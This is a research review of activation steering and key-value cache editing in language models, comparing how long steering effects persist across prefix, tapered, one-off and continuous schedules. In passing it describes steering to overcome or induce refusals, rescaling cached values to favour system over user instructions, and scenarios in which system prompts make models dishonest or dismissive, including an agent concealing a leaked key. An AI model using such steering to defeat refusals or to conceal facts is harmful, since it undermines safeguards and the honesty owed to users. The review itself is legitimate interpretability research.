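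There is reason to expect a difference-of-means vector to have an extra disadvantage in the prompt. The vector records how activations differ when a text already expresses the concept. Adding it at a generated position can directly raise the scores of suitable next words. If it is added at an early prompt token, later layers must first turn it into keys that attract attention from the answer and values that carry the concept there. Averaging and subtracting activations does not select a direction with these properties.

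Training does select for them, because the quantity that it minimises covers the whole target answer:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, with the edit)

yₜ is token t of an answer that averages about 100 tokens. In prompt-only training, every answer token can influence v, and for all but the first, that influence runs through attention to the edited positions. This rewards a lasting effect, but the answer's own text weakens the reward. When the model predicts token 80 during training, it reads 79 tokens of an answer that already contains the concept, and those tokens also help it predict token 80. The vector can help most where the earlier words give no hint of the concept, which will often be near the start. A trained vector could therefore score well by getting the concept into the opening, since the model can then continue it from the text.

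The directions of the trained vectors are consistent with the idea that prompt-only and all-position steering need different vectors. Bao and colleagues compared vectors for the same concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives had similarities above 0.5. The similarity between prompt-only and all-position vectors was below 0.25, though never negative.

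Steering strength may also explain some failures. The trained prompt-only directions had lengths of 10 to 40 before multiplication by α, while the all-position directions were mostly shorter than 10. An untrained vector with a coefficient that suits all positions may be far too weak when applied to only a few prompt tokens, as the gap between Gao and colleagues' limits of 3 and 50 suggests. Bao and colleagues tried another untrained method, directly editing cached keys and values, on Qwen2.5-32B. It scored only 0.180, but they used strengths from earlier work on other models and did not tune them.

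Untrained vectors sometimes work when added to the prompt. Turner and colleagues used one to change the topic of a completion, and Klerings and colleagues used one to change a verb. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues added difference-of-means vectors for AxBench concepts to every prompt token, and the concepts appeared in more answers as the coefficient increased. All of these edits included words in the prompt, often most of them, whereas Bao and colleagues' four tokens in Gemma contain only formatting. An untrained vector that fails at those four tokens might still work on the words of the question.

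## Experiments that edit the key-value cache once

Bao and colleagues say their trained prompt-only vectors work mainly by "implicitly editing the KV cache". An experimenter can also edit the cache directly, once, before the model starts generating text.

### How cache steering works

Belitsky and colleagues developed cache steering to make small models reason step by step before they answer. They start with pairs of prompts, where each prompt contains several solved questions followed by an unsolved one. The solutions in the positive prompt include reasoning steps written by GPT-4o, while those in the negative prompt give only the final answers.

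The model processes both prompts, and the experimenters record the key and value of the last token in every layer. This is typically the line break after the label "assistant", which introduces the reply. It can attend to the whole prompt, so its states can reflect whether the examples contained reasoning. For N pairs, the steering vectors in each layer are

S_key = (1/N) Σ (key in positive prompt − key in negative prompt)

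S_value = (1/N) Σ (value in positive prompt − value in negative prompt)

For a new question, the experimenters wait until prefill is complete and then change the stored entry of the matching token in every layer:

new key = key + c_key · S_key

new value = value + c_value · S_value

The two coefficients were chosen for each model and benchmark with a small search, which also covered the number of pairs and the number of solved examples per prompt. In nearly every final setting, c_key was zero, while c_value ranged from 1 to 10. The main results therefore come almost entirely from editing values.

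The cache needs no further edits during decoding, because every later token can read the edited entry. Belitsky and colleagues also argue that editing only once makes the method more stable. When an experimenter edits the residual stream at every step, each edited token reads earlier edited ones, so the changes can compound. A stored key or value, by contrast, goes through no further layers.

The change does not build up across layers in the edited token, but it can build up in new tokens that attend to the edited one. For example, a new token can attend to an edited value in layer 5, which changes its input to layer 6, where it can attend to another edited value. The change can also enter the new token's own keys and values.

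### Accuracy, answer length and cost

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen2 and Phi-4 families. Besides GSM8K, they used multiple-choice questions on school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and physical common sense (PIQA). The table shows averages over the six models, which chose the most probable token at every step.

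| Benchmark | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, activation steering | Accuracy, cache steering | Answer length in tokens, no steering → cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 121 → 304 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 65 → 299 |
| PIQA | 65.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 119 → 364 |
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 174 → 181 |

Cache steering changes output length a lot on every benchmark except GSM8K, where the models already wrote out their reasoning, but it changes accuracy much less. It was more accurate than no steering in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but in only 14 when the models sampled their tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did about as well as cache steering.

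Llama-3.1-70B gained more on two harder benchmarks. Its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 40.4% to 45.0%, and the step-by-step prompt produced the same gain. On a subset of the MATH problems, its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6%, whereas the prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations, but it had received more tuning. For activation steering, Belitsky and colleagues tried three coefficients at a few middle layers and kept the number of pairs and examples fixed. Activation steering also added its vector at every generated token, while cache steering edited the cache once. Editing the residual stream only at the last prompt token would have been a closer comparison.

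In a sensitivity test on ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.7% without steering. Raising c_key from 0 to 0.4 made little difference. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% with c_value near 6 and fell below 52% beyond 8, so too strong an edit reduced accuracy but did not cause a sudden breakdown. Increasing the number of solved examples per prompt from one to three lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 52.4%, a larger change than the gain from steering.

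Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while activation steering took about 15. Adding one vector requires very little arithmetic, so much of this gap probably comes from the software that intervenes at each step.

All of these measurements describe finished answers. For the multiple-choice tasks, Belitsky and colleagues appended "So the correct choice is" to the answer and read off the model's choice. They did not measure the effect by token position, so their results cannot show whether it was as strong at token 300 as at token 3.

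### Steering the values alone

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) first tried editing both keys and values, then switched to editing values alone. At a coefficient of 1, editing both left only 27% of outputs coherent. Pustovit argues that this happens because positional encoding rotates keys but not values, so adding keys from different positions mixes incompatible rotations. This is plausible, but changing a key also changes attention weights exponentially, which could damage the outputs even without rotation.

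The steering rule in each layer is

V_steered = V_base + α(V_good − V_bad)

Here V stands for the stored values of a whole cached text, so the edit can span many tokens, whereas cache steering edits only one. V_good and V_bad come from 30 pairs of code examples. The two examples in each pair share their structure and variable names, but only the good one handles errors and checks its inputs. Pustovit gave the steered models 15 coding tasks and counted defensive patterns in the code, on a scale from 0 to 9. An output counted as coherent if its syntax was valid.

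| α | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: coherent | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 27% |

The best coefficient for Qwen is close to the point of collapse, so even a one-off edit can fail if the coefficient is slightly too large. The edit also interfered with other information in the cache. In a separate test with a vector for formal style, Qwen answered 72.5% of 200 questions correctly from stored facts without steering. Accuracy was the same at α = 0.7 but fell to 40.5% at α = 2.

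Putting the code examples in the prompt as text scored 3.67 on Qwen and 3.80 on Llama. At its best, value steering achieved 43% of the improvement from the text examples on both models. The cache itself does not explain this gap, because when Pustovit computed a cache from a text in advance and loaded it in place of the text, the outputs were identical to those from the text on all 700 questions tested. The averaged difference in values must therefore leave out much of what the full text provides.

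Pustovit next edited a third of the layers at a time, using the best coefficient for each model.

| Layers edited | Qwen3-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |

Editing the middle third of the layers produced the whole effect on Qwen and 80% of the improvement on Llama. (Pustovit reports 92% for Llama by comparing scores without subtracting the baseline.) Editing the last third did almost nothing, perhaps because few layers remain to act on the change. The number of remaining layers cannot be the only factor, however, because editing the first third leaves more of them but was less effective than editing the middle.

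With only 15 tasks, small differences in these scores mean little. In another test with the same coefficients, a defensive-coding vector scored 1.27 on Qwen and 1.87 on Llama, both about 0.6 lower than in the sweep. The gap between the middle and last thirds on Qwen is twice that size. As with cache steering, the scores cover complete outputs, so they don't measure how the effect varies by position.

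### Cache edits and residual-stream edits at the same position

Adding αv to the last prompt token's residual stream at layer 10 changes that token's keys and values in every later layer, both directly and through the vector's effect on the layers in between. Editing the token's stored value at layer 11 instead leaves its key and value at layer 12 unchanged, because the token's own computation has already finished. The edit affects only later tokens.

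| | Residual-stream edit | Cache edit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the edited token's own later layers | They process the altered stream | None |
| Stored entries that change | Keys and values in all later layers | Only those the experimenter edits |
| Relation between key and value changes | Both follow from the same vector | The experimenter can set them separately |
| Effect of a very large coefficient | Normalisation limits the keys and values | Values can grow without limit |

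The third row matters for Zhu and Zhu's theorem, which relies on one vector changing both the attention a token receives and the information it contributes. A value-only edit cannot raise the edited token's attention score. If w is a head's attention weight on the edited token, the head's output changes by

w · c_value · S_value

This holds exactly in the first edited layer. In later layers, the reading token's query may have changed too. Since the size of the change is proportional to w, later tokens dilute a cache edit just as they dilute a residual-stream edit.

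A cache edit is applied after normalisation, so doubling the coefficient doubles the edit's contribution at a given attention weight. This lack of a limit, noted in the last row, may help explain why Qwen collapses suddenly between α = 2 and α = 3.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that the key-value cache does not store the residual stream, so editing the stream after prefill normally means processing the prompt again. The experiment avoided this by saving the stream at the chosen layer during prefill, adding the perturbation to it and redoing only the computation after that point. The resulting cache exactly matched one produced by full recomputation.

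### Opening words and lasting effects

If editing the cache once changes the finished answer, steering does not have to be reapplied at every token to have that effect. The result doesn't show how long the edited entry itself matters, because after the first changed word, the generated text could sustain the behaviour on its own.

Belitsky and colleagues' examples suggest that the opening of an answer matters a lot. They asked Llama-3.2-1B why 16 plants had died in an experiment. Without steering, the answer began "The correct answer is B" and then explained. With steering, it began "To understand why 16 of the plants did not survive" and gave B at the end. The second opening naturally leads to a longer answer, and to any benefit from reasoning before choosing. The small effect on GSM8K is consistent with this account, since the models already reasoned there, but a lower c_value may also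 have contributed (1 to 3 for GSM8K, compared with 4 to 10 for the other benchmarks).

In a test of reasoning styles, the edit sometimes controlled how an answer began but not how it continued. Belitsky and colleagues built vectors for five styles and applied each to 20 questions with the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. For numbered steps, causal chains and analogies, 90% to 95% of answers had the intended structure. For a style that states a strategy and then carries it out, every answer began with "Strategy:", but only 35% had the full structure, and many repeated the word in a loop. For a style with bracketed premises, most answers began with a bracketed word or phrase, but only 15% followed the pattern. The researchers suspect that the edit was too strong for the strategy style and that the bracketed style was rare in the model's training data.

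Defensive code is harder to explain by the opening alone, because error handling usually comes after a program's first words. Pustovit's results are therefore weak evidence that the edited cache also affects later text directly. But one input check can make the next more likely, so without scores by position, both explanations remain possible.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger effects by rescaling values already in the cache. Their method, V-Steer, applies when a system instruction such as "answer in English" conflicts with a user instruction such as "answer in French". After prefill, they multiply the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25 in selected heads. This changes how much each instruction contributes to a head's output without changing that head's attention weights.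 Across three models and several prompt formats, the share of answers that followed the system instruction rose from 4–18% to 70–92%. Answers could be up to 600 tokens long, and V-Steer slowed decoding by only about 1%.

They chose the heads in which the user instruction contributed more than the system instruction to the score of the answer's first word. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing these heads brought compliance to 79–86%, while editing only the remaining heads left it at 5–16%. The heads that matter for the first word therefore also largely determine whether the finished answer complies. This may be because the first word determines whether the rest of the answer complies, but the same heads could also keep using the rescaled values throughout the answer.

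Neither V-Steer nor cache steering has been tested in a way that separates these possibilities. Vitenko's replay found that edited cached states had little effect on later tokens, but it used a different kind of edit, made in the residual stream at paragraph breaks. One direct test would be to restore the original cache after the first ten generated tokens. Another would be to use V-Steer to favour English, then force the answer to begin with two sentences in French. If the model then returned to English more often than with an unedited cache, the edited values would still be influencing the answer after those two sentences.

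## Experiments that stop or taper the steering during generation

An experimenter can test persistence by steering the first k positions, stopping, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Any remaining effect can come only from altered cached states or from the text the model wrote under steering. Prompt edits and one-off cache edits also act only at the start, but a stop test can vary k while keeping the vector, layer and starting position the same.

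Let Bₖ(t) be the behaviour at token t when steering covers k positions, B_full(t) the behaviour when steering never stops, and B₀(t) the behaviour of the unsteered model. The share of the effect that survives the stop is

retention = [Bₖ(t) − B₀(t)] / [B_full(t) − B₀(t)], for t > k

Suppose that at token 200, 20% of answers are polite without steering, 90% with continuous steering and 76% when steering stops after five tokens. Continuous steering then adds 70 percentage points and brief steering adds 56, so retention is 56/70, or 80%. High retention means steering the later tokens adds little. It doesn't rule out decay, because the effect of continuous steering may be shrinking too.

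The result also depends on how the experimenter sets the steering coefficient. Using the same coefficient for every k shows what the later edits contribute. Experimenters can instead choose the best coefficient for each k to find the most useful schedule in practice, but a short schedule may then succeed because its coefficient is larger.

### Prefix Steering on five tasks

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They compared spans of one and five tokens against no steering, a written instruction, and full steering, which adds the vector at the last prompt token and at every generated position.

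Three of the five tasks concern a quality of the whole answer, which could be up to 512 tokens long. These tasks are refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench, expressing positive sentiment, and being polite. The other two concern the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour. To check whether steering reduced accuracy, Zhu and Zhu used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and the mathematics problems for the formatting tasks.

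They steered in two ways. One was the ordinary addition of a difference-of-means vector. The other was COAST, a method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) that turns the residual stream to a chosen angle with the steering vector without changing its length. Many vectors satisfy these two conditions, and COAST picks the x that minimises

(x − ĥ)ᵀ Σ (x − ĥ)

Here ĥ is the original stream scaled to unit length. The experimenter estimates Σ from ordinary activations, and it sets the weight given to each unintended change. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* reports up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition when both methods overcome refusals equally often.

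Zhu and Zhu first varied how long they steered OLMo 3 7B, measuring control with HarmBench. Steering only a short prefix of each answer kept most of full steering's effect on safety and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. Steering for longer made the answers only modestly safer and reduced accuracy further.

They then varied strength and duration together. A stronger edit partly compensated for a shorter prefix, consistent with their result on replacing many weak edits with one strong edit. Increasing the strength of full steering made the answers only slightly safer and greatly reduced accuracy. At comparable safety, one-token and five-token steering preserved more accuracy than full steering.

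The same pattern appeared across the four models and five tasks, though not in every case. Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control and preserved more capability than full steering, though full steering sometimes had a stronger effect on behaviour. The pattern also held with COAST, so longer activation vectors cannot be the only reason full steering harms capability.

Neither written instructions nor steering was best in every case. Instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the formats, while steering worked better for safety and the other format.

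For the first three tasks, the judge gave each complete answer a single label. In Zhu and Zhu's example of a refusal, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Qi and colleagues had shown that forcing an opening like this can be enough to keep an answer harmless. The judge may also label an answer "polite" because it begins courteously, so these results don't show whether tone fades between token 20 and token 500.

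### Controlling an answer's format after the reasoning

The formatting tasks are more informative about persistence because the steered behaviour appears at the end. Zhu and Zhu used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One task required the answer to end with "The answer is" followed by the result inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The other required the same sentence with the result in plain text.

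Each difference-of-means vector is the average difference, over 50 problems, between activations at the last prompt token with and without an instruction to use the format. Another 50 problems were used to choose the layer and strength, and the remaining 400 were used for evaluation.

Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The judge accepted an answer only if its last line had the required form, and ignored any earlier use of the phrase. Steering one or five tokens at the start still often controlled this last line, even though the model then worked through the problem without further steering.

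Plain text is a harder test than boxing. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an edit that produces plain text has to override that tendency at the end of the reasoning, while an edit that favours boxing works with it. The written instruction was also less effective than steering at producing plain text.

These results rule out an explanation based only on an opening word such as "Sorry", but the generated text could still sustain the effect in other ways. The model might mention the required format early on or avoid typesetting commands throughout its reasoning, either of which would make a plain final answer more likely. Alternatively, the edited token might stand in for the missing instruction when the model writes the last line. This is plausible because the vector comes from a position just after such an instruction.

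Zhu and Zhu do not determine the mechanism. Building a clean cache from the finished reasoning just before the last line could distinguish between the two explanations.

Their scores also combine short and long solutions. To measure decay, an experimenter could plot the success rate against the number of tokens between the last edit and the final line. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the comparison should include full steering on the same problems.

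### How the choice of strength affects the comparison

Zhu and Zhu tried only four relative strengths for additive steering: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The table shows how far each strength turns the residual stream if the steering vector is perpendicular to it.

| Relative strength | Angle by which the stream turns |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 1 | 45° |
| 10 | 84° |

The grid has no settings that turn the stream by between 6 and 45 degrees. If full steering works best at a relative strength of 0.3, the nearest settings are 0.1, which may be too weak, and 1, which may do serious damage. A single edit might work well at 1, and would then look better partly because its best strength was on the grid. The search for COAST used finer steps. From the same starting angle, its five settings turn the stream by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. Short prefixes also did well with COAST, so the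 coarse grid probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

The experimenters chose the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. If the unsteered model answers 50% of the questions correctly, a setting that scores 40% passes. Losses above that floor don't affect the choice, so this rule could select a setting with a large drop in accuracy for a tiny gain in control. Full steering might lose much less capability with slightly less control.

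*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) set stricter limits, allowing contrastive activation addition to reduce capability by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, in four models and for seven behaviours. In the example above, the 1-point limit would require a score of at least 49%. Steering that met these limits could still damage abilities that the chosen benchmarks did not cover.

The selection is also noisy because it used only 50 examples. For a model that answers half of 50 questions correctly, the standard error is 7 points, so a setting with a true score of 45% could easily fall below a 40% floor by chance. Zhu and Zhu's curves over several strengths depend less on this selection, although each additive curve covers only four.

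The way the vectors were computed may also favour short prefixes. Zhu and Zhu computed every vector from activations at the last prompt token, which is where Prefix Steering begins. Full steering adds the same vector at hundreds of generated positions, where the behaviour may correspond to a different direction. Bao and colleagues found that vectors trained for the prompt differed considerably from vectors trained for all positions. A fairer test would also include full steering with a vector computed from generated tokens.

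Stopping steering early both reduces the number of steered tokens and confines them to the start of the output. *A Coin Flip Per Token* shows that the number matters on its own. Steering a random fraction of tokens kept most of the effect of steering all of them and harmed fluency less, both when reducing toxicity and when inducing emotions. The best steering strength was higher when a smaller fraction of tokens was steered. Some of the benefit of steering a five-token prefix may therefore come from steering only five tokens, regardless of their position.

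*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a design that separates these factors by varying only which tokens receive the vector. The number of edits, the vector, the layer and the strength per token stay the same. A version for Prefix Steering would compare steering the first five positions with steering five positions chosen at random.

### Tapering the coefficient

Instead of stopping abruptly, an experimenter can lower the coefficient as the answer goes on. Zhu and Zhu tried a linear and an exponential schedule on OLMo 3 7B:

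linear: αₜ = α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)

exponential: αₜ = α₀ · e^(−t/128)

Position t = 0 is the last prompt token. The linear schedule reduces the coefficient to zero after K positions, and the exponential schedule halves it about every 89 tokens.

Dynamic Activation Composition is one of two tested rules that adapt the steering to the text instead of following a fixed schedule. At each step, it computes the next-token probabilities without steering and with a trial coefficient of 2, then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions as the coefficient, up to a maximum of 2. Once the text makes the steered continuation likely anyway, the divergence is small and the steering weakens. If the distributions move apart later, the steering strengthens again. Each step requires extra computation.

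Adaptive Activation Steering uses a classifier that estimates from the residual stream how strongly the target concept is present. With p for that estimate, a number between 0 and 1, the coefficient is

αₜ = 12 · (1 − p)

The push is zero when the classifier is certain that the concept is present and grows as the concept fades.

On the five tasks, full steering, the tapered schedules and the adaptive rules had stronger effects than short prefixes in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but generally preserved less capability. If it were essential to renew the steering whenever the behaviour weakened, the adaptive rules should have had a clearer advantage.

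*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, by Jiaqing Xie, uses a much steeper taper:

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

In this formula, k sets the steepness of the taper, not the number of steered tokens. For mathematics problems, Xie set ω to 0.5 and found that k = 3 or 4 worked best. The added direction came from a sparse autoencoder, and Xie rescaled each steered activation to the norm it had before steering.

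The table gives the coefficient as a percentage of its starting value. The last column is the sum of the coefficients over an infinitely long answer, with the starting coefficient counted as 1.

| Schedule | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token prefix | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Five-token prefix | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Xie's taper, k = 4 | 20% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 1.3 |
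| Xie's taper, k = 3 | 30% | 2.3% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | 1.6 |
| Exponential taper | 99% | 96% | 92% | 46% | 128.5 |

Xie's taper is close to a one-token prefix, while Zhu and Zhu's exponential schedule steers for a long stretch and fades gradually. The sums only roughly approximate the total steering, because rescaling limits the effect of a large coefficient.

With a constant coefficient of 600, Gemma 2 2B produced the word "Since" repeatedly. A constant coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy but did worse than the steep taper. Milder tapers, with k = 1 or 2, also lowered accuracy. The next table compares the best tapered results with the results of adding one word to the prompt. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

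| Model and test | No steering | Tapered steering | One added word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 5.8% | 18.9% | 18.4% ("Since") | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 22.4% | 52.2% | 51.6% ("to") | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 64.7% | 70.8% | 68.3% ("to") | 80.6% |

Adding a word without any steering produces nearly the same improvement. The steering may therefore do little more than start the answer in a way that leads to written reasoning, which the model then continues from its own text. This would explain why such a steep taper is enough, and why continuing to steer towards the same opening word leads to repetition.

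Xie kept the coefficient constant for other formatting tasks, such as writing entirely in lower case, because earlier work had done so. Constant difference-of-means steering raised the share of lower-case answers from 0% to 96%. Tapering the coefficient would be a useful test here, because the model has to avoid a capital letter at the start of every sentence and name.

### Early steering and collapse

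*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, an ICML 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, distinguishes two kinds of failure in open-ended answers: repetition collapse, in which the model gets stuck repeating itself, and truncation collapse, in which the answer ends too early. The researchers defined numerical criteria for each and tested seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment.

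Collapse could be abrupt, and how easily it occurred depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector was meant to increase or reduce that behaviour. A coefficient that is safe for increasing a behaviour may therefore be too large for reducing it. Zhu and Zhu tested only increases in safety, positive sentiment and politeness, so their results may not hold for decreases.

Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the steering effective. This result, from a different model and set of behaviours, supports stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that most of a Llama model's outputs broke down at a coefficient of about 80, whether they steered only the last prompt token or all output tokens. That fits less easily with a benefit from stopping early, but both results can be true because the schedules may still differ in how many answers collapse at lower coefficients.

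Collapse under full steering can inflate the retention measured in a stop test. Suppose the unsteered model never shows the behaviour. Under full steering, 30% of answers collapse and don't show it, and 90% of the intact answers do, so the overall rate is 63%. Steering only a short prefix causes no collapse and produces the behaviour in 70% of answers. Retention, the short-prefix rate divided by the full-steering rate, is then 111%, but among intact answers it is only 78%. The short prefix is the better choice for a user because it avoids collapse, even though its steering effect in intact answers is weaker.

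### Starting the steering late

Delaying the first edit tests whether steering has to shape the opening of an answer. Vitenko did this with Qwen3-1.7B on 200 mathematics questions, applying the vector against doubt at every paragraph break after the delay. Unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens.

| Delay in tokens | Mean answer length | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
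|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,981 | 48.6% | −4.0 (−9.9 to +1.9) |
| 256 | 1,870 | 51.5% | +2.5 (−2.6 to +7.6) |
| 512 | 2,049 | 46.9% | −1.0 (−5.8 to +3.8) |
| 1,024 | 2,152 | 44.2% | +1.5 (−2.3 to +5.3) |

Steering that began after 1,024 unsteered tokens saved almost as many tokens as steering that began at the first paragraph break. The accuracy intervals are too wide to show whether any delay is better than another.

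On 400 questions that included these 200, steering that began after 256 tokens removed 89% of doubt paragraphs, and steering that began after 1,024 tokens removed 73%. Most of this difference probably comes from doubt the model wrote before steering began. Unsteered answers averaged 3,716 tokens, so if doubt were spread evenly, removing all of it after token 1,024 would remove about 72% of the total. The comparison is rough because doubt is less common at the beginning and some answers end before steering begins.

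On 387 questions, Vitenko also started steering only after the model had given the same trial answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. This cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (−3.2 to +2.7). The vector still worked after the opening and a long stretch of ordinary reasoning.

These tests show that new edits work late in an answer, but not what would happen if the edits stopped. In a separate test, at paragraph breaks where the model had originally written "Wait", a single edit at a quarter of the usual strength reduced the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random vector of the same length reduced it only to 94.1%. Vitenko followed the text for just 60 tokens, so the test can't show whether the edit affected later paragraphs.

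### Which behaviours continue after steering stops

Refusal is the clearest example of a behaviour that continues after steering stops, because the first few words of a response largely determine whether the model refuses. Step-by-step reasoning in response to a question seems to work similarly, since adding one word can have nearly the same effect as steering. For these behaviours, continuing to steer mainly adds to the drawbacks.

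The format of a final answer can also persist after steering stops, even though the model writes that answer much later. The evidence covers four models, but only mathematics problems and two closely related formats. Positive sentiment and politeness persisted enough to satisfy a judge of the whole answer, but scoring each sentence separately might still show that they fade.

Suppressing doubt probably requires continued steering, because doubt can return at each paragraph break and, in Vitenko's replay, the cached edits barely changed the words that followed. A direct test would steer every paragraph break up to token 256, then stop. If the share of later paragraphs that begin with doubt returned to the unsteered level of about 40%, suppression would need continued steering. If it stayed low, either the doubt-free text at the start must be enough to keep doubt from returning, or the cached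 edits must have more effect at paragraph breaks than the replay could show.

Toxicity and emotional tone lie somewhere in between. Steering a random fraction of tokens produces most of the effect, but those edits continue throughout the answer. This shows that the model can maintain the behaviour for some number of tokens without a new edit. Experiments could measure that number by lengthening the gaps between edits until the behaviour starts to weaken.

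## Steering over long answers and many conversational turns

If a behaviour fades while steering continues throughout an answer or conversation, the cause cannot be that later tokens were left unsteered. Under continued steering, one behaviour stayed constant for fifty paragraphs, while another weakened within ten turns. In other experiments, the behaviour persisted but the text got worse.

### Doubt over fifty paragraphs

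When Vitenko's vector against doubt was added at every paragraph break, the share of paragraphs that opened with doubt stayed between 0.0% and 0.5% up to the 50th paragraph, compared with 16% to 47% without steering.

The size of the disturbance does not explain this. In tests on whole answers, three random vectors with the same relative strength had effects ranging from a 33% decrease to a 25% increase in the number of doubt paragraphs.

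Steering shortens answers, so fewer steered answers reach the late positions. This probably biases the late-position data against Vitenko's result, because answers in which the vector failed would contain more doubt and run longer, and should therefore be overrepresented among those that reach paragraph 50.

The count could still miss some decline because it covers only English markers such as "Wait". On hard competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. If these switches become more common later in an answer, the count will understate how often the model expresses doubt there.

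The effect is also so strong that a change in it would be hard to detect. Suppose steering divides the odds of doubt by 1,000 early in the answer, where the unsteered rate is 16%, and by only 180 late in the answer, where it is 47%. The steered rates would be 0.02% and 0.49%. Both lie within Vitenko's range, even though the effect has become more than five times weaker. Repeating the test at a lower coefficient would make such a change easier to detect.

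Vitenko's result also says little about how long a single edit lasts, because each edit has to work for only one token.

### Compassion over ten turns

Each answer in a conversation becomes part of the context for the next, so damage to the text can carry over into later turns. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They used a system prompt to tell the model to be dishonest or dismissive, while steering it back towards honesty or compassion at all positions, including the system prompt and the user's messages.

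One study compared fixed-coefficient steering, which adds αv to the residual stream h at every token, with two methods that edit h at only some tokens. Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and p = h · v̂ is the projection of h onto v̂. A classifier that separates aligned from misaligned answers provides a threshold m for p.

target method: h′ = h + (s − p)v̂, only if p < m

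mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v̂, only if p < m

The target method moves every token whose projection is below the threshold to the same projection s on the aligned side. The mirror method moves a token further the lower its projection is. With α = 4, it moves a token from 1 unit below the threshold to 7 units above it, and a token from 0.1 below to 0.7 above. Neither method changes tokens above the threshold.

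In the compassion test, a second copy of the model played a distressed user in 40 conversations of ten turns each. Another language model scored each answer for compassion and coherence. The results below are for Llama.

| Over ten turns | Fixed coefficient | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Coherence | Declines | Holds | Holds |
| Repetition within an answer | Rises from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 | Rises modestly | Stable |
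| Repetition of earlier turns | Most | Intermediate | Least |
| Projection onto the steering vector | High and constant | Much lower, approaching the aligned model | Much lower, approaching the aligned model |

With the fixed coefficient, the model stayed compassionate, but its text got worse as it increasingly repeated itself. Repetition of earlier turns is weak evidence of worsening text, because it rises even without steering as the conversation grows and there is more text to match. Repetition within a single answer doesn't automatically rise in this way, although longer answers leave more room for it.

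The constant projection may simply reflect the added vector, so the compassion scores are better evidence that the effect lasted.

The honesty test had 20 scenarios of five turns. The model played an agent responsible for a failure, such as publishing a live access key, and the user asked about a different concealed fact in each turn. All three methods kept honesty close to the level of a model with an honest system prompt, and the answers stayed coherent. Repetition within an answer remained below 5%, but the test was half as long as the compassion test, so repetition might have grown in a longer test.

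On Qwen, steering also kept both behaviours steadier than without it. Herbster and colleagues found no sign that continued steering wears off within ten turns.

### A concept that weakens despite renewed edits

*DIAL* reports the opposite result. Its score for how strongly an answer expresses the intended concept, such as a Shakespearean style, fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10, even though the steering stayed active at every token. A written instruction in the first turn did worse and ended near the unsteered level.

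The share of the effect that remains depends on the unsteered score b at each turn:

share retained = (0.69 − b₁₀) / (1.13 − b₂)

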